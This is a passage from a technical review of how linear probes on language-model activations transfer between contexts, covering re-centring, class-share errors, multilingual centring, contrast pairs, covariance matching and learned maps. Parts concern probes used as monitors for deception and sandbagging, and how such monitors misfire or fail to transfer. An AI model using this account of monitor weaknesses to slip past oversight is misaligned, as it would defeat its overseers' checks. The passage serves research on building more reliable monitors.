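Re-centring subtracts a constant vector, so it can correct only an offset. In image classification, where offsets are often large, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, raised accuracy on corrupted photographs from 55.6% to 59.2% by centring with 64 unlabelled images. For brain scans, by contrast, *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) concludes that a shift of each dataset as a whole does not explain why decoders fail across datasets.

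### When the shares of the classes differ

The overall mean depends on how common each class is. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two class means, $u$ the vector from the negative mean to the positive one, and $p$ the share of positives. The overall mean is then $m + (p - \tfrac{1}{2})u$. If $u$ is the same in both contexts, the difference vector is

$$\mu_S - \mu_T = (m_S - m_T) + (p_S - p_T)\,u.$$

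The first term is the offset that needs correcting, and the second is an error. If 50% of the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive, the error is $-0.4u$, or 0.4 of the gap between the classes.

Suppose there is no offset at all and the class means are $4\sigma$ apart. Without re-centring, the probe misclassifies 2.3% of each class. With re-centring, and a source that is half positive, the results are:

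| Positives in the target | Error, as a share of the gap | Missed positives | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 34.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.02% | 34.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.499 | below 0.01% | 49.8% |

The last row resembles the conditions a deployed monitor faces, since attacks and deception are rare in ordinary traffic. The mean of the target data is then almost exactly the mean of the harmless examples, so re-centring puts the cut-off in the middle of the harmless examples and the monitor flags about half of them.

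At 90% positives, re-centring reduces the error only if the true offset lowers the scores by more than $1.6\sigma$, because the mistaken correction itself lowers every score by $1.6\sigma$. If the offset raises the scores, re-centring always makes accuracy worse, since the uncorrected probe misclassifies at most about 10% of examples, mainly the negatives, whereas the re-centred one misclassifies 31%.

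Someone who knows roughly how common positives are in the target can avoid the error by weighting the labelled source examples to give the same share of positives before calculating $\mu_S$. For a monitor on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, this means comparing the traffic's mean with the mean of the harmless source examples. The two terms with $u$ then cancel, provided that $u$ is the same in both contexts.

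Centring each context separately works worst when each context contains only one class, such as honest replies from one prompt and deceptive replies from another, because it makes the two class means identical. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) shows that little signal may remain after that. In tests of probes trained to distinguish factual from hallucinated answers, across three language models and three datasets, removing the direction between the class means lowered the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499.

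### Centring by language

The main evidence for re-centring in language models comes from work on multilingual text. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, suggested that a sentence's representation is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. They averaged the representations of Wikipedia sentences in each language and subtracted that average from the language's sentence representations. Then, for each of 3,000 sentences, they looked for its translation by choosing the sentence in the other language whose representation had the most similar direction.

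Centring raised retrieval accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8% in multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R, another multilingual model. Retrieval is a different test from moving a probe because it compares directions measured from the origin. Moving the origin can therefore change which sentences are most similar, but it would not change a probe's ranking.

Centring also lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the language, from 96.0% to 85.3% in multilingual BERT. An accuracy of 85.3% is surprisingly high, since a linear classifier should do no better than chance if every language has exactly the same mean. With static word embeddings, centring lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance for 44 languages. Accuracy probably stayed high in BERT because the subtracted averages did not exactly match the means of the classifier's inputs.

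Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared the directions and amounts of variation around each language's mean for 88 languages in XLM-R, to see what differences remain once the means are equal. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than 5° or a stretch of less than 1.6 times. They also shifted representations from one language's mean to another's and restricted them to the second language's subspace, which raised the share of predicted tokens in that language from 10% to 47%. The difference between the means therefore affects the model's output as well as the geometry.

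A probe may fail to transfer between two languages even if they show similar variation, because Chang and colleagues' measure ignores labels. If a concept direction reversed between the languages, the total variation along it could stay the same.

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes in one language and tested them on others without retraining. They used newer models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One task, in English and seven other languages, was to predict whether a question has a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" At the layer with the best transfer, the accuracy of the probe trained on English fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer.

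Adding the difference between the two languages' means substantially raised average accuracy across layers, but accuracy remained below that of probes trained in the test language. The improvement shows that an offset caused part of the loss. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in orientation and stretching explain the rest.

They calculated the means from translations of the same questions, so both languages had the same share of false premises and the class-balance error could not arise. They also report that non-parallel text can approximate the means, but such text does not guarantee equal shares, so the error could arise there.

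### Contrast pairs

Comparing two versions of the same example removes an offset without estimating the mean of the context. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), the two versions are the same question completed with "yes" and with "no". A simple model of their activations is

$$x_i^{\pm} = m_i \pm a \pm \tfrac{1}{2} y_i u,$$

where $m_i$ is everything the two versions have in common, $a$ is the effect of the word itself, and $y_i$ is 1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if "no" is. Subtracting one from the other gives

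$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = 2a + y_i u.$$

The subject matter, the preceding text and any offset are all in $m_i$, so they cancel. A frozen probe can use this too, by scoring both answers and comparing the scores, but this requires running the model on each question twice.

The effect of the word, $2a$, does not cancel, so a CCS probe can get a perfect score on its objective without detecting truth, by always assigning probability 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no". Researchers therefore first normalise the activations, subtracting the mean of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version and the mean of all the "no" versions from each "no" version. This removes the effect of the word, and the difference within a pair becomes $(y_i - \bar{y})\,u$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $y_i$.

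This is re-centring applied to pairs, so unequal shares of "yes" and "no" answers cause the same error. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, $\bar{y}$ is 0.8 and the differences are $0.2u$ and $-1.8u$ instead of $u$ and $-u$. The midpoint between them is again off by 0.4 of the gap.

A single normalisation also fails if $a$ varies between groups of questions, for instance because their templates differ. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes averaging the two activations in each pair, clustering these averages, and normalising the "yes" and "no" versions within each cluster. In the simple model, the average of a pair is $m_i$, which does not depend on the correct answer, so the clusters should reflect topic or format rather than truth. But if one topic has mostly "yes" answers, normalising it separately also removes part of the truth signal.

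This approach might help where mixed templates caused CCS to fail, as in the quirky Mistral model. It would not undo the reversals in Gemma's conversations, because subtracting a mean does not change the sign of $u$.

### Matching covariances

Unlabelled activations show how a context's points spread as well as where their mean is. Covariance matching uses both. It centres the target activations, rescales them so that they have no correlations and equal variance in every direction (a step called whitening), and then gives them the source's covariance and mean:

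$$h' = \mu_S + \Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T^{-1/2}\,(h - \mu_T).$$

Unlike re-centring, covariance matching can correct scores that are too spread out. It can also partly correct for a change in the noise. In the earlier example of a logistic probe whose noise cancelling failed in the target context, covariance matching would lower the error rate from 18.6% to 9.1%, compared with 2.3% after refitting.

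The repair is incomplete because many matrices give the target activations the right covariance, and the formula gives one of them, with no evidence that it is the correct one. In this example, the correct matrix subtracts the second entry from the first and leaves the second unchanged. A complete reversal of the classes can leave the covariance unchanged, and then matching does nothing. A difference in class proportions between the two contexts also distorts the estimate, because the gap $u$ between the class means contributes $p(1-p)\,uu^\top$ to the covariance, where $p$ is the share of positives. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 with equal classes and 0.09 with 90% positives.

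Estimating a covariance takes far more data than estimating a mean. With 4,096 entries per activation, the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct values. After centring, 500 target activations vary along at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,597 is zero and $\Sigma_T^{-1/2}$ does not exist. With enough examples it exists, but it greatly magnifies directions whose estimated variance is small, including those that are mostly noise.

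Lee and colleagues found that, even without a change of context, whitening the activations before fitting a logistic probe lowered its average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. This happened even though their datasets have between about 4,000 and 20,000 examples. They attribute the drop to magnified noise. The penalty on large weights may also suit whitened activations less well.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has equal variance in every direction. In the same experiments, the difference of means alone had an AUROC of 0.834, and adjusting it with a shrunken covariance raised this to 0.920. Shrinkage might also make covariance matching between contexts safer, but these tests were all within one dataset.

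### Learned linear maps

If examples come in matching pairs, such as a question and its translation, least squares can learn a matrix $M$ that turns target activations into source ones. The matrix can repair turns and stretches, and an added constant can handle the offset. For a probe with one output,

$$w \cdot (Mh) = (M^\top w) \cdot h,$$

so applying the map and then the old probe is the same as using a new set of weights. Fitting $M$ involves about 16.8 million numbers when activations have 4,096 entries, while refitting the probe directly involves 4,097.

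If there are fewer training pairs than entries, the map can usually reproduce every pair exactly, even if the two contexts are unrelated, so it can only be tested on new pairs. Dai and colleagues' learned matrix may have overfitted in this way.

Learned maps have, however, worked very well on translations. Libovický and colleagues fitted one for each pair of languages, using 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs and activations with 768 entries. Retrieval accuracy on other sentences reached 98.3% in multilingual BERT and 99.6% in XLM-R, well above centring. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a map made transferred probes perform nearly as well as probes trained in the test language. They had far fewer false-premise questions than activation entries, so they used the matrix with the smallest norm that fits the training pairs. That matrix turns every new activation into a weighted sum of source training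 activations, which may keep the probe's input close to the data it was fitted on.

A learned map saves labels only if it comes from parallel text other than the labelled source questions and their translations, as Xiao and colleagues suggest for larger applications. A translated question has the same label as the original, so anyone with those translations already has labelled target examples and could train a new probe on them. Methods that use parallel text can also need a lot of it. *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) describes using 5,000 unlabelled sentences per language to estimate means, but about 100,000 parallel sentences per language pair to realign a model.

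The same idea can be used to transfer probes between models, since running the same text through both models gives matching pairs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code or language identity. Retraining those probes on the same features restored their performance, so the problem was the old probe weights rather than the features.

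### Using a few target labels

With labelled target examples, the simplest repair is to keep $w$ fixed and refit only the constant $b$. Ten examples of each class give the midpoint between the class means with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22\sigma$. When the classes are $4\sigma$ apart, misplacing the midpoint by that much raises the error rate only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Re-centring would need 100 unlabelled examples for the same precision, as well as the right share of positives. A few labels would also reveal a reversed ranking, which no mean or covariance can detect reliably.

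Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose principal components. Their search starts with no components. At each step, it adds each remaining component in turn to those already chosen, trains a probe on the source data using that set, and keeps the addition that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. To avoid testing the probe on examples that guided the search, they split each target dataset into five parts and tested on the part left out of the search.

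The search ended with an average of 15 components for the insider-trading reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The resulting probes had an AUROC of 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on target data, with all 100 components, reached 0.936 and 0.869. By this standard, the language-model judge's selection recovered 78% of the possible improvement on the reports and 25% on sandbagging.

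Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the target labels used to identify it also help fit the probe to the target. Suppose a source probe has weights (1, 1) on two components, while the target's concept direction is (1, −1). The full probe gives both target classes the same score, but dropping the second component lets it separate them. The search can therefore improve the probe by removing components whose source weights have the wrong sign for the target. Even if source and target weights were unrelated, about half of the 100 components would have the right sign by chance, so the search would still have many useful components to choose from.

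The selected components give some support to this explanation. Only five were selected for more than one target, and none for all three. Random selections of the same sizes would share three or four on average, so the search seems to have found mostly different directions for each target instead of one general subspace for deception.

Choosing the components that best separate the target classes did not work reliably either. Yoo and Skapars ranked components by their weights in a probe trained on target data, then fitted a new probe on the top-ranked components using source data. The new probe did well on the insider-trading reports but worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but have higher values for deceptive replies in one and for honest replies in the other. A probe fitted on source data then gives that component the wrong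 sign for the target.
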